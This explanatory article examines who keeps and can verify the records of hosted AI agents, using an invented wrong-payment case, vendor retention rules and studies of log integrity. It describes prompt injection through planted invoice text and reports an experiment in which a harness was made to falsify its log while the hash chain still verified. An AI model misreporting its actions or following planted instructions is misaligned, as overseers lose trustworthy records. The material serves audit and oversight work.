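# The trust root of a hosted AI agent: who controls the record of what it did, and whether the user can check it

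## Who is the trust root for a hosted agent's record?

A hosted AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a bank connection, on computers its user does not control. The company that runs those computers, the vendor, usually also keeps the record of each run: the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, the settings and the times. A user who wants to know what the agent did, in what order and on whose instruction therefore has to ask the vendor. This becomes a problem when the vendor's own system may have caused harm, because the user then depends on the vendor for the evidence.

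In security engineering, a trust root is a party or component that everyone assumes is trustworthy and that every other check depends on. The vendor is ordinarily the trust root for a hosted agent's record. Outside parties such as banks and mail providers also hold parts of the record, but those parts cover only the agent's interactions with outside systems.

### The parts of a hosted agent

A language model by itself turns text into text. When Anthropic opened its Claude models to developers in 2023, a developer sent a prompt, received a completion and had to build everything else, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). An agent needs a program, called the harness, that runs the model in a loop. The harness assembles each prompt, passes the model's requests to the tools, feeds the results back to the model and writes the log.

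Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) formalize this picture in *VET Your Agent*. Their agent consists of a core and a list of tools the core may use. The core takes the transcript so far and returns an output *y* and a set of tool calls. The trace of a run is the sequence (*y*⁰, *T*⁰), (*y*¹, *T*¹), … , (*y*ⁿ, *T*ⁿ), where each *T* lists the tools called at that step, with their inputs and results. An ideal log would contain the whole trace and the configuration that produced it.

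Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the loop for its customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes several other parts: a sandbox, where the model's code runs; a vault, which holds access tokens for outside services; a proxy, which fetches a token from the vault and makes the call; and a session, the append-only log of the run. An early version kept all the components in one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. The engineers then moved the log outside the container, where a restarted harness can read it and continue from the last event. Customers may run the sandbox on their own infrastructure, but the loop and the session log stay with Anthropic.

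Anthropic tells customers that they can reconstruct a whole run from its session at any point. But when a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness may summarise earlier events or drop old tool results. The session may then hold a full document when the model received only a summary. To explain what the model did, someone investigating a mistake needs the text as the model received it.

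### One payment, step by step

In an invented case, a small firm asks a hosted agent to pay the ten supplier invoices in a shared folder. Nine payments reach the right suppliers, but the tenth, for 4,200 euros, goes to an account unconnected to the supplier. The table traces that payment, assuming that an outside company runs the folder and the vendor runs everything else up to the bank.

| Step | Record | Who writes it | Who could change or omit it |
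|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the payments | Request in the session log; any copy the user saves | Vendor; user | Each for its own copy |
| The harness opens the invoice | File-access entry; tool result in the session log | Storage company; vendor | Each for its own entry |
| The harness builds the prompt and sends it to the model | Model input, model version, settings | Vendor | Vendor |
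| The model returns a payment call with payee, account and amount | Model output | Vendor | Vendor |
| The proxy fetches the bank credential and sends the request | Vault and proxy logs | Vendor | Vendor |
| The bank executes the payment | Request log, account statement | Bank | Bank |
| The harness reports back to the user | Tool result and final message; any copy the user saves | Vendor; user | Each for its own copy |

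Only the vendor records what happens between the invoice leaving the folder and the payment request reaching the bank. The wrong account number was introduced then, unless it was already on the invoice.

The bank's record is independent but limited. It shows the account and the amount, but the bank never saw the invoice. The record also may not show that an agent was involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own actions. The bank statement may therefore look as if the firm's bookkeeper sent the money.

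### A familiar trust root

Secure websites rely on the same kind of assumption. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certification authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that address. A digital signature, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, is a mark that only someone with a secret key can make but anyone can check. The browser accepts the signature because the authority is on a list, the root store, that came with the device or the software. No higher authority vouches for it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, calls such a party a *trust anchor* and defines it as "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed". AKIT's *root of trust* entry takes a harsher definition from international standards, describing a component that must always behave as expected "because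 its misbehavior cannot be detected".

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Microsoft's root store included Fina, while those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Fina said that the certificates were internal tests and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, so it kept looking for misuse but found no evidence of any.

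A firm that asks its vendor about a wrong payment is in roughly the same position as Cloudflare was, but with fewer options. Microsoft could block Fina's certificates within hours without disrupting the rest of the web. The firm has only one vendor and no second authority to consult about a finished run.

### Four properties of a record

A record can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

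A log entry has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. The basic tool for checking this is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one digit of an account number changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edit to an old entry breaks every later link. A party that holds the entire chain can still hide an edit by recomputing the chain from that entry onwards, unless an outsider has kept a recent fingerprint to compare against. A signature shows which key holder signed an entry, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a signer commits to the accuracy of a record without proving that the action happened.

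A record is complete if no relevant entry is missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example in which an agent's chained and signed log passes every check and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid signatures do not show which of these happened.

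Availability means that the record still exists when a question comes up, and that the person who needs it can get it. In the same constructed case, a storage migration destroys an hour of the approval log. Zhao argues that an auditor must then return a verdict of "undecidable" on any email from that hour, since an approval missing from the surviving files may well have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure. The user is in much the same position when a vendor deletes records at the end of their retention period.

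Confidentiality means only the right people can read the record. The firm's invoices contain prices, names and bank details, which could leak from any party that stores a copy. Confidentiality therefore conflicts with the other properties, because the obvious ways to protect a record against loss and tampering are to store copies outside and keep them for a long time. Zhao suggests that a second record should hold only the fields an auditor needs. For a payment, these might be the account, amount, time and reference number.

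### Why separate the actor from the record-keeper

The argument for separating the actor from the record-keeper is old. Figuera (2026) puts it this way in *Notarized Agents*: "The actor is not a reliable narrator of its own actions". If an attacker hijacks an agent or a bug misdirects it, the code that went wrong also writes the account of what happened. An operator with something to hide can rewrite that account before the user sees it. As precedents for separation, Figuera cites Mesopotamian contracts from about 3000 BCE, on clay tablets that bore the seals of named witnesses, along with Roman notaries and modern court reporters.

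Companies have always kept their own books, but auditors can check those books for omissions. They start from documents that outsiders hold, such as third-party confirmations, and trace them into the ledger. For an agent's log, there are normally no comparable outside documents to start from.

Zhao turns this into a short proof. Suppose the party under audit may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and independent writers are always accurate. In one history, the agent makes payments *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also makes payment *c* without approval and leaves *c* out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. But "every payment had approval" is true only of the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Signing or chaining the log doesn't change this,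 because *c* was never in it.

These assumptions favor the audited party, and the problem is worse if that party can also invent entries. If the log of approvals is complete, a single unapproved payment found in independent records can refute the claim that every payment was approved. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved payment.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in each one. They then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, the coding agent aider, and made it falsify that log. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. A separate process kept a second log by watching the traffic to the model and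 the programs that ran, and this log exposed all 28 falsifications.

Comparing records with the second log caught alterations more reliably than careful reading did. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the most discriminating of three AI examiners flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. In a later set of runs, comparison with the outside log, under rules the team had fixed beforehand, caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. The tasks were short coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and reading a framework's code does not reveal what a vendor keeps on its own servers. But the hash chain's failure had nothing to do with task length, because the chain protects whatever the harness writes, accurate or not.

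### Three overlaps that people run together

"The vendor keeps the log" can describe three different arrangements, and a vendor can fix one while leaving the others alone.

When an agent writes its own log, a hijacked or faulty agent can misreport what it did. A vendor can reduce this risk through internal engineering. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its session log outside both the sandbox where the model's code runs and the process that runs the agent loop. This better protects the log from an attacker who gains control of the sandbox, but it doesn't protect the user from the vendor, whose harness still writes each event.

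Even if every entry was accurate when it was recorded, a vendor that holds the only copy of the log can edit or delete it later. Unlike the vendor's own signature, a recent hash of the log kept by an outside party can expose later edits.

The vendor's choice of what to log is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a record can leave out important facts without containing anything false. A draft standard for agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's technical rules, lists seven minimum fields for an audit entry. Zhao points out that these include the action the agent requested but leave out details such as the recipient. A vendor could meet that minimum and still log the 4,200 euro payment without the account number, the one fact the firm needs, and no hash or signature could recover the missing number.

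### The objection from contracts, reputation and audits

Vendors already have strong reasons to keep honest records. A company with thousands of business customers would lose far more from one exposed forgery than it could gain in a dispute over a single payment. Employees would have to falsify the records, and any of them might talk. Customers can write logging duties and inspection rights into their contracts. The accounting profession is also getting involved. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk.

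Most wrong payments are presumably ordinary errors that a vendor has little reason to hide, and most logs are probably good enough for investigating them. When Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their outside log, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from one harness.

These restraints depend on somebody discovering the misconduct. A customer who sues for breach of contract has to prove the breach, and the proof is likely to be in the vendor's log. The vendor's reputation suffers only if it is exposed, which also requires evidence. Incentives also don't prevent bugs or stop an intruder the vendor hasn't noticed in its systems. And not every operator has a large reputation to lose. Grigor and colleagues, for example, cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

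Audits help more, but they assess a company's systems and controls in general. The certifier did not observe the agent paying the tenth invoice and cannot say which account number the model produced. The customer also has to trust the certifier. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for two widely used security certifications, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and of steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve disputes this and attributes the similarity between its reports to standard industry templates, as Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes. A company that held one of those certificates could not have told from the certificate whether the accusation was true.

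A good contract and a credible audit may well be enough for a firm deciding whether to let an agent pay its suppliers. They make a false record less likely, but they do not give the firm a way to recognise one in a particular dispute.

### Separation moves the trust root

Adding an independent record-keeper does not remove the need to trust someone. Zhao's proof assumes that independent writers record accurately. Grigor and colleagues, who want users to be able to check an agent without trusting its host, assume that the outside services the agent calls behave as specified. In Figuera's proposal, those services sign receipts for what they observed. This requires a registry of the services' keys, signed by a party Figuera calls a "trust root operator".

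In the experiment with the second log, whoever ran the sandbox could also have rewritten the log. To test for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls and found them byte-for-byte identical to those in the log. The check worked because the model provider was a separate company. When one company supplies the model and runs the harness, as Anthropic does with Managed Agents, it holds both the provider's copy and the session log, so agreement between them proves much less.

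Deceiving the user now takes more people. If the vendor and the bank keep separate records of the payment, a false entry by either shows up as a mismatch unless the other falsifies its own record to match, and the two have little reason to cooperate.

The web took this route after 2011, when attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Certification authorities remained in use, but engineers introduced public logs of the certificates they issue, and many browsers now reject a certificate without proof that it was entered in at least two logs. Cloudflare acknowledges that the logs reveal a bad certificate only after it has been issued, and that they work only if somebody reads them. Fina's certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which operates such logs and sells monitoring of them, missed its own case for about eighteen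 months, until outsiders reported it.

### Ninety days later

Suppose the supplier asks for its overdue payment and, ninety days after the agent's payment, the firm asks the vendor what went wrong. There are three possible explanations. The agent may have misread the invoice. It may have obeyed text that a fraudster planted in the invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. Or a vendor employee or an intruder in the vendor's systems may have altered the agent or its payment request.

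The wrong payment by itself is consistent with all three. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for agent audit logs, treats each harm as a sequence of steps: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which human it consulted and where the command ran. For the invoice, the sequence would look something like this.

| Record | What it would help to decide | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
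| The invoice file as it stood that day, hidden text included | Whether the right account number was there, and whether anyone had planted instructions | The firm or its storage company |
| The exact text the model received, with any summaries and other documents | Whether the error arose before the model, and whether planted text came from elsewhere | Vendor |
| The model's output at that step | Whether the model produced the wrong number | Vendor |
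| Model version, standing instructions, tool settings and harness version | Whether the agent ran in the configuration the firm had chosen | Vendor |
| The payment request as sent and as received | Whether the number changed after the model produced it | Vendor; bank |
| The approval, with the account number it covered | Whether a person at the firm accepted the wrong account | Vendor, or the bank if it asked for approval |
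| Staff access logs, and an outside hash of the session log | Whether anyone changed the agent, the request or the log | Vendor; the outside party, if there was one |

If someone at the firm clicked "approve" in the vendor's chat window, the vendor's log shows a click under that person's user account. Unless the entry also includes the account number that was on the screen, nobody can tell what the person approved.

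Each explanation leaves a different pattern in the complete records. If the model misread the number, the text it received contains the right number and its output contains a wrong one. If converting the file to text garbled the number, the model received the wrong number, and the fault lies with the harness or a tool. If there was a prompt injection, the text the model received contains an instruction or a substitute number, and the output follows it. Interference by the vendor's staff or an intruder could appear as a correct output followed by a different number at the bank, an unfamiliar configuration, or a log that no longer matches a hash stored externally.

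A vendor, or an intruder with enough access, could alter the payment request and then edit the stored output to match. The stored output, the invoice and the bank's entry would then look exactly as they would if the agent had misread the invoice. Running the agent again on the same invoice would not show which had happened, because a model can give different outputs for the same input.

Without the vendor's help, the firm can use its own file and the bank's records to establish that the money went to the wrong account, and it can search the invoice for planted text. If the invoice is clean, the firm still has to rule out planted text in anything else the agent read, and then determine whether the cause was an honest mistake or an alteration. Both steps depend on records that only the vendor wrote and that it may no longer have after ninety days.

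## What do vendors record, how long do they keep it, and who can see it?

Whether the firm can get an answer after ninety days depends largely on which product it bought. If it had built its agent on Anthropic's developer interface, Anthropic would normally have deleted the prompts and outputs within 30 days. With Managed Agents, the session log would still exist unless someone at the firm had deleted it. If an employee on a Claude Enterprise plan had given the job to Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files and connected apps, an administrator might be able to retrieve the transcript for six years. Under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic would not have stored the prompts or outputs.

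Vendors apply different rules to consumer accounts, business accounts and APIs. In a business account, the organisation's administrators set policies and retrieve records. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

### Audit logs and session content

An audit log records who did what and when. Session content consists of the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. People call both "logs", so a firm that believes it has the logs may have no session content.

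Anthropic lets the owners of an Enterprise organisation export audit logs for the past 180 days. Each entry gives the time, the event type and, where available, the person, device and internet address. Chats appear only as unique identifiers, without titles or content. The organisation's Primary Owner has to run a separate data export to get the content. For the 4,200 euro payment, the audit log could show that the bookkeeper started a conversation at 10:14 and uploaded a file, but not which account number the agent read.

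Enterprise customers can also connect their own software to Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies audit events and session content. Its activity feed keeps events for six years, and new events are available within a minute, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. The feed contains no prompts or replies, so the customer's software has to request those separately. Recording starts only when the Primary Owner turns the API on, and Anthropic cannot add earlier events.

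The Compliance API gives developers much less. Anthropic extended it to its developer platform on 30 March 2026, but Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) says that the API does not log interactions with the model. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* still lists conversation content as unavailable for that platform. An administrator could look up who created the access key that the payment agent used, but would have to find the agent's output elsewhere.

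OpenAI offers a compliance log to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. In a June 2026 version of its help page, OpenAI describes the log as immutable and append-only, but keeps entries for only 30 days. Customers who want a longer record have to download the log continuously and store it themselves. A firm that has not done so cannot recover older entries from the log, but it may still find the chat in the employee's account, because OpenAI by default saves business chats until the user deletes them.

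### Retention periods by product

The vendors spread their retention rules over many pages. Anthropic covers consumer accounts in *How long do you store my data?*, commercial accounts in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and agent sessions in *Retrieve session transcripts*. OpenAI covers consumer chats in *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* and has a separate guide for developers. These pages have no publication date, although Anthropic's transcript page mentions a change from October 2026 and OpenAI's developer guide mentions one from September.

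| Product | What the vendor records | Retention period | What the customer can retrieve | What stays with the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Chats and coding sessions | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chat history in the account | Safety scores on flagged chats, for up to 7 years |
| Claude Enterprise: chats | Prompts, replies, files | Indefinite by default; custom periods start at 30 days | Data export; Compliance API | Flagged chats, for up to 2 years |
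| Claude Enterprise: audit events | Sign-ins, new chats, uploads, settings changes | 6 years in the activity feed | Last 180 days by export; the whole feed through the Compliance API | Nothing stated |
| Claude Enterprise: Cowork on the user's computer | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | 6 years by default, or the organisation's custom period | Transcript through the Compliance API | System prompt, tool definitions, images, PDFs, raw reasoning |
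| Claude Enterprise: Cowork in the cloud | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | No default limit | Transcript through the Compliance API | Images, raw reasoning |
| Claude developer interface | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | No message text through the Compliance API | Any stored prompts and outputs |
| Claude Managed Agents | Session transcript | Until the customer deletes it | Session transcript | Flagged sessions, for up to 2 years |
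| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chat history in the account | Copies needed for legal or security reasons |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Chats; compliance log | Chats: indefinite by default, custom periods start at 90 days. Log: 30 days | Chat history; compliance log | Items deleted through the compliance interface, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI developer interface | Prompts, responses, safety classifications | Abuse-monitoring logs: up to 30 days. Agent state: until deletion | Stored responses | Abuse-monitoring logs |

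Two of Anthropic's pages describe the default data retention for its developer interface differently. *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, which implies that Anthropic stores the text in the meantime. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both could be true, since "within 30 days" is only an upper limit, but a developer investigating a payment from last week could not tell from these pages whether Anthropic still had the text.

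Customers on smaller plans have less control. In privacy commitments updated on 8 January 2026, OpenAI promises control over data retention to Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers, but not to ChatGPT Business customers.

The sales channel also determines which company holds the record. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell access to Claude models through their clouds. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud provider handles the data under its own retention rules. Microsoft's customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription. A firm that processes its invoices with Google's managed version of Claude would therefore have to ask Google, rather than Anthropic, for what remains of the record.

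Vendors revise these pages in place, but a firm that asks in December about a payment made in September needs to know the rules that applied in September. An earlier version of the rules for Cowork survives because the Internet Archive, an outside party, saved a copy.

### Cowork before and after August 2026

That copy, from 27 March 2026, is of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Cowork was then a research preview, which Anthropic had turned on by default for business customers. Anthropic warned that its audit logs, Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity, and told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. The conversation history was stored on each employee's computer, and administrators could not manage or export it centrally. Administrators could receive telemetry, a stream of technical events, but Anthropic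 cautioned that this did not replace audit logging.

If a firm had used Cowork for the ten invoices that month, the only transcript it could get would have been on the bookkeeper's laptop. The employee whose work was in question would have held that transcript, and it would have been lost if the laptop was lost or wiped.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta feature that let enterprise customers retrieve a transcript of each session in Cowork or in Claude Code, its programming agent. The transcripts were held on Anthropic's servers and included prompts, responses and tool activity, along with a verified user identity and timestamps. The feature did not cover Claude Code on the web, Claude Code through the developer platform, or sessions that ran through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds.

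By December 2026 the interface had left beta for Cowork and Claude Code, and Anthropic had added beta coverage of other products, including its Chrome extension. The exclusions for Claude Code remain. Customers on the cheaper Team plan can use Cowork, but only Enterprise organisations can access the transcripts. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, no longer includes the warning about regulated work. It confirms that the Compliance API captures Cowork sessions but does not mention data exports.

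Anthropic makes the new transcript from the traffic it receives. When Cowork runs on an employee's computer, the app sends each request to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic stores the conversation there without installing anything else on the device. The transcript therefore shows what somebody asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, but not what happened on the computer. If Claude asks the app to run a script that moves files, the transcript contains the request and whatever text the app sent back, but no independent record of which files moved.

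For the wrong payment, several of the omissions would matter:

- PDFs and images appear only as placeholders. If the app sent the invoice as a PDF, an investigator could not read the account number in the transcript. If a tool had first converted the invoice to text, the text would be there, although the interface returns only the first 10,000 bytes of each tool result unless the administrator asks for more.
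- A marker replaces the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the model, and the transcript leaves out the definitions of the tools.
- When the app shortens a long conversation, the transcript carries a marker at that point and continues with the new version. If the organisation has set a finite retention period, Anthropic also withholds part of the rewritten text.
- Anthropic lists human approval decisions among the events in its telemetry stream, but not among the contents of the transcript. A firm that never set up the stream may be unable to show who approved the payment.

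The record of who gave an instruction also has gaps. When Cowork runs a scheduled task in the cloud, the agent owns the session, and a separate field identifies the person who started the run. No field gives the task's name or schedule, so if the firm had several scheduled payment tasks, an investigator would have to work out from the prompts which one had paid the tenth invoice.

If the app supplies an earlier reply from Claude that Anthropic cannot match to a response it captured, Anthropic marks the reply's authorship as unverified in the transcript. This helps an investigator who suspects that someone altered the conversation on the employee's computer. It doesn't protect against a false record at Anthropic, because the label depends on Anthropic's own stored copy.

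Missing entries are harder to interpret. Anthropic uses the reason "not captured" both for messages it never recorded and for messages its data-handling policies withhold from the customer. It tells developers that a record may exist despite this label. A request for a missing local session returns the same error whether the session never existed, belonged to an organisation the customer cannot access, had passed its retention period or fell under zero data retention. An auditor following Zhao's rule would have to return "undecidable" in each case, even though Anthropic may know the answer.

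Still, for investigating an ordinary mistake, this is a great improvement on the situation in March. An administrator can now read the agent's tool calls without the employee's laptop, often years later. But Anthropic also now holds another copy of sensitive material, for six years by default. The interface doesn't mask passwords or personal data, so anyone with the right access key can read what colleagues typed. If an organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, Anthropic keeps records of sessions on employees' computers for at most 30 days.

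Those local sessions are also captured only while the Compliance API is on. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, advises turning it on before employees get access, because nobody can later recover sessions from a period when it was off. A firm that turns it on only after an incident has no central transcript of the local session that caused the incident.

### Zero data retention

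Under zero data retention, the vendor does not store the prompt or the response after it answers a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms have reason to want this, because data that the vendor never stored cannot leak from its archive or be browsed later by its staff. But if the customer keeps no record of its own, the text that would explain an agent's wrong payment may no longer exist.

Zero data retention can be anything from a setting that developers choose themselves to a negotiated contract, according to *Zero Data Retention in AI*, an IntuitionLabs buyer's guide that covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. Anthropic may still keep content where the law requires it, and can hold inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session. OpenAI's version excludes customer content from abuse-monitoring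 logs, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Zero-retention agreements mostly don't cover hosted agents, because the agents need stored state to continue a task. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, and zero retention applies only when the customer hosts the agents and stores the transcripts itself. OpenAI's agents endpoint is also ineligible for zero retention and keeps its state until it is deleted. If a developer with a zero-retention agreement uses one of these features, the feature's own retention rule applies to that data. The stored record helps in reconstructing what the agent did, but a customer who assumed the agreement covered everything may be surprised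 that it exists.

Safety monitoring has limited zero retention further. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026. Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. It says that its staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic logs each access.

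That retention serves Anthropic's safety work and does not give the customer a record. A developer whose agent runs on one of these models knows that Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days but cannot retrieve it through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* specifies that turning retention on applies only to later requests, so it does not recover anything older.

Many regulated companies found the 30-day rule difficult, and both vendors have looked for a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one that the company developed with more than 100 customers. Automated systems still look for misuse across a rolling window of traffic, but the customer can store the underlying data in its own cloud account, and flags go to the customer's staff. OpenAI began testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing,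 in August 2026. It sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide now lists it as an option for customers who provide their own storage.

These systems could leave a customer with more evidence than older forms of zero retention did, because the monitoring data is kept in the customer's own storage. However, Anthropic's Managed Agents service will not run sessions for customers on the zero-retention version of its new safeguards, so a firm that wants a fully hosted agent still has to let Anthropic keep the transcript.

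### What deletion removes

Deleting chats gives users some control over what a vendor knows about them. When a Claude or ChatGPT user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history immediately, and the vendor removes it from its own systems within 30 days unless a safety exception or a legal hold (a requirement to preserve records for a court case) applies. In the meantime, the vendor may still hold text that the user can no longer see. OpenAI may also keep temporary chats, which never enter the history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat FAQ*.

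An employee may delete a chat to hide something from their employer. Suppose the bookkeeper had approved the wrong account in a Claude chat and then deleted the chat. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains that the Compliance API would still list the chat and its time of deletion, but not its name or messages. The administrator would know that something was missing. If the bookkeeper had instead deleted a Cowork session that ran in the cloud, the session endpoints would no longer return it, and the administrator would see no sign of the deletion in the list.

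Customers can delete an agent's records by accident. Anthropic's Claude Tag agent works inside the messaging service Slack, and Anthropic deletes the agent's transcripts when someone deletes the Slack channel or disconnects the workspace. An administrator tidying up old channels could destroy the record of everything the agent did in them. Shortening an organisation's retention period has a similar effect on a larger scale, because the Compliance API immediately stops returning local sessions older than the new limit. Lengthening the period again does not restore content that has already expired.

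A retention period chosen for privacy may be too short for disputes. Thirty days is long enough to notice a failed software task, but a supplier whose payment terms are also 30 days might not complain until the record has been deleted. Keeping everything indefinitely would avoid this but weaken confidentiality. A firm could keep records of payment tasks longer than casual chats if the vendor's settings allowed it. Anthropic lets organisations set different periods for chats and projects, but each period applies to the whole organisation, so a department with strict privacy needs can shorten the record for everyone.

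### Hidden reasoning

Many current models generate intermediate text, which Anthropic calls *thinking*, before they answer or call a tool. The model uses this text to try approaches and check results. To an investigator, it looks like the most promising part of the record because it might show why the agent chose the wrong account.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting gives customers the model's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model or receive an empty field, which is the default on Anthropic's recent models. The company says that summaries prevent misuse while preserving the key ideas. It charges for the full reasoning either way. Compliance API transcripts omit even the summaries.

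Each block of reasoning also comes with an encrypted copy of the full text, which the developer's software must send back unchanged when the agent continues after a tool call. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes finding one of these copies in the session files on his computer, with about 600 characters of encrypted data and no readable reasoning. Anthropic holds the key, so a customer who saves the encrypted copy may have the complete reasoning behind a payment but would need Anthropic to decrypt it and would have to trust Anthropic's account of what it says.

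A summary can mislead without anyone intending it. If the original reasoning mentioned two account numbers and the summarising model kept only one, an investigator might conclude that the agent had never considered the other, and could not check this from the transcript.

Access to the full reasoning text would help, but it would not establish why the agent chose that account. Suppose the model wrote, before the tenth payment, that it should pay a certain account because the invoice gave it. The firm could check the invoice and might find the mistake at once. But the model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answer, and the text is not a measurement of the computation that selected the account number. The payment call also depends directly on everything else in the prompt, so a planted instruction could change the account without appearing in the reasoning. The model could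 also write a plausible justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

An investigator could look for the cause by having the agent process the invoice many times with the suspicious text and many times without it, then comparing how often it produced the wrong account. To test whether the reasoning made a difference, the investigator would have to edit or remove it and repeat the runs. Customers cannot do this on Anthropic's newest models. The server ignores any text a developer writes into an empty reasoning block, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

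## What can a faulty or compromised vendor do to the record?

A retention period applies only to entries the vendor's software wrote. A bug can leave an entry out, and anyone who gains enough access to the vendor's systems can change the agent, the log or both. When the small firm asks about its 4,200 euro payment, the vendor could therefore give a wrong answer in good faith.

There are four broad causes. A software fault is an error nobody intended. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access the vendor granted. An outside intruder gets in without permission, often with a stolen password, key or access token. The vendor's managers may also decide to change the agent or the record and hide this from the customer.

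| Cause | What could change | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Most simply the log, through missing entries; also the instructions, the choice of model, the output or the use of credentials | Often nothing; an action with no log entry, if the user knows of the action from elsewhere |
| Insider | Whatever that person can reach: instructions, model settings, outputs, credentials, stored log entries | A sudden change in the agent's behaviour; possibly nothing if only the log changed |
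| Outside intruder | Whatever the stolen account or key opens, from credentials to the agent's code, model and log | Actions nobody requested, under a legitimate user's name; a warning from the vendor, perhaps weeks later |
| Vendor acting deliberately | Any of these, in every copy the vendor holds | A conflict with a record that someone else holds; a leak |

The user can rarely identify the cause from the log alone, since a missing entry looks the same whether a bug, a thief or a manager is responsible. Outsiders can help by testing their own accounts, because a fault often affects many customers, while an alteration aimed at one customer will not show up in anyone else's tests. A vendor that has suffered a break-in also has some reason to search for traces of it, but one that altered a log on purpose would be investigating itself.

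### Missing entries in Microsoft's Copilot logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works with an organisation's own files and mail. When it summarises a file, the audit log should show that Copilot opened the file on a particular person's behalf. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without this entry appearing in the log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance. Korman found it while trying to generate log entries to test a product.

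Suppose an employee leaves for a competitor and the employer searches the log to see whether they had read the customer list. An empty result would normally suggest that they had not. During the fault, it could also mean that they had read the list through Copilot. A check of the log's integrity would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had altered an entry.

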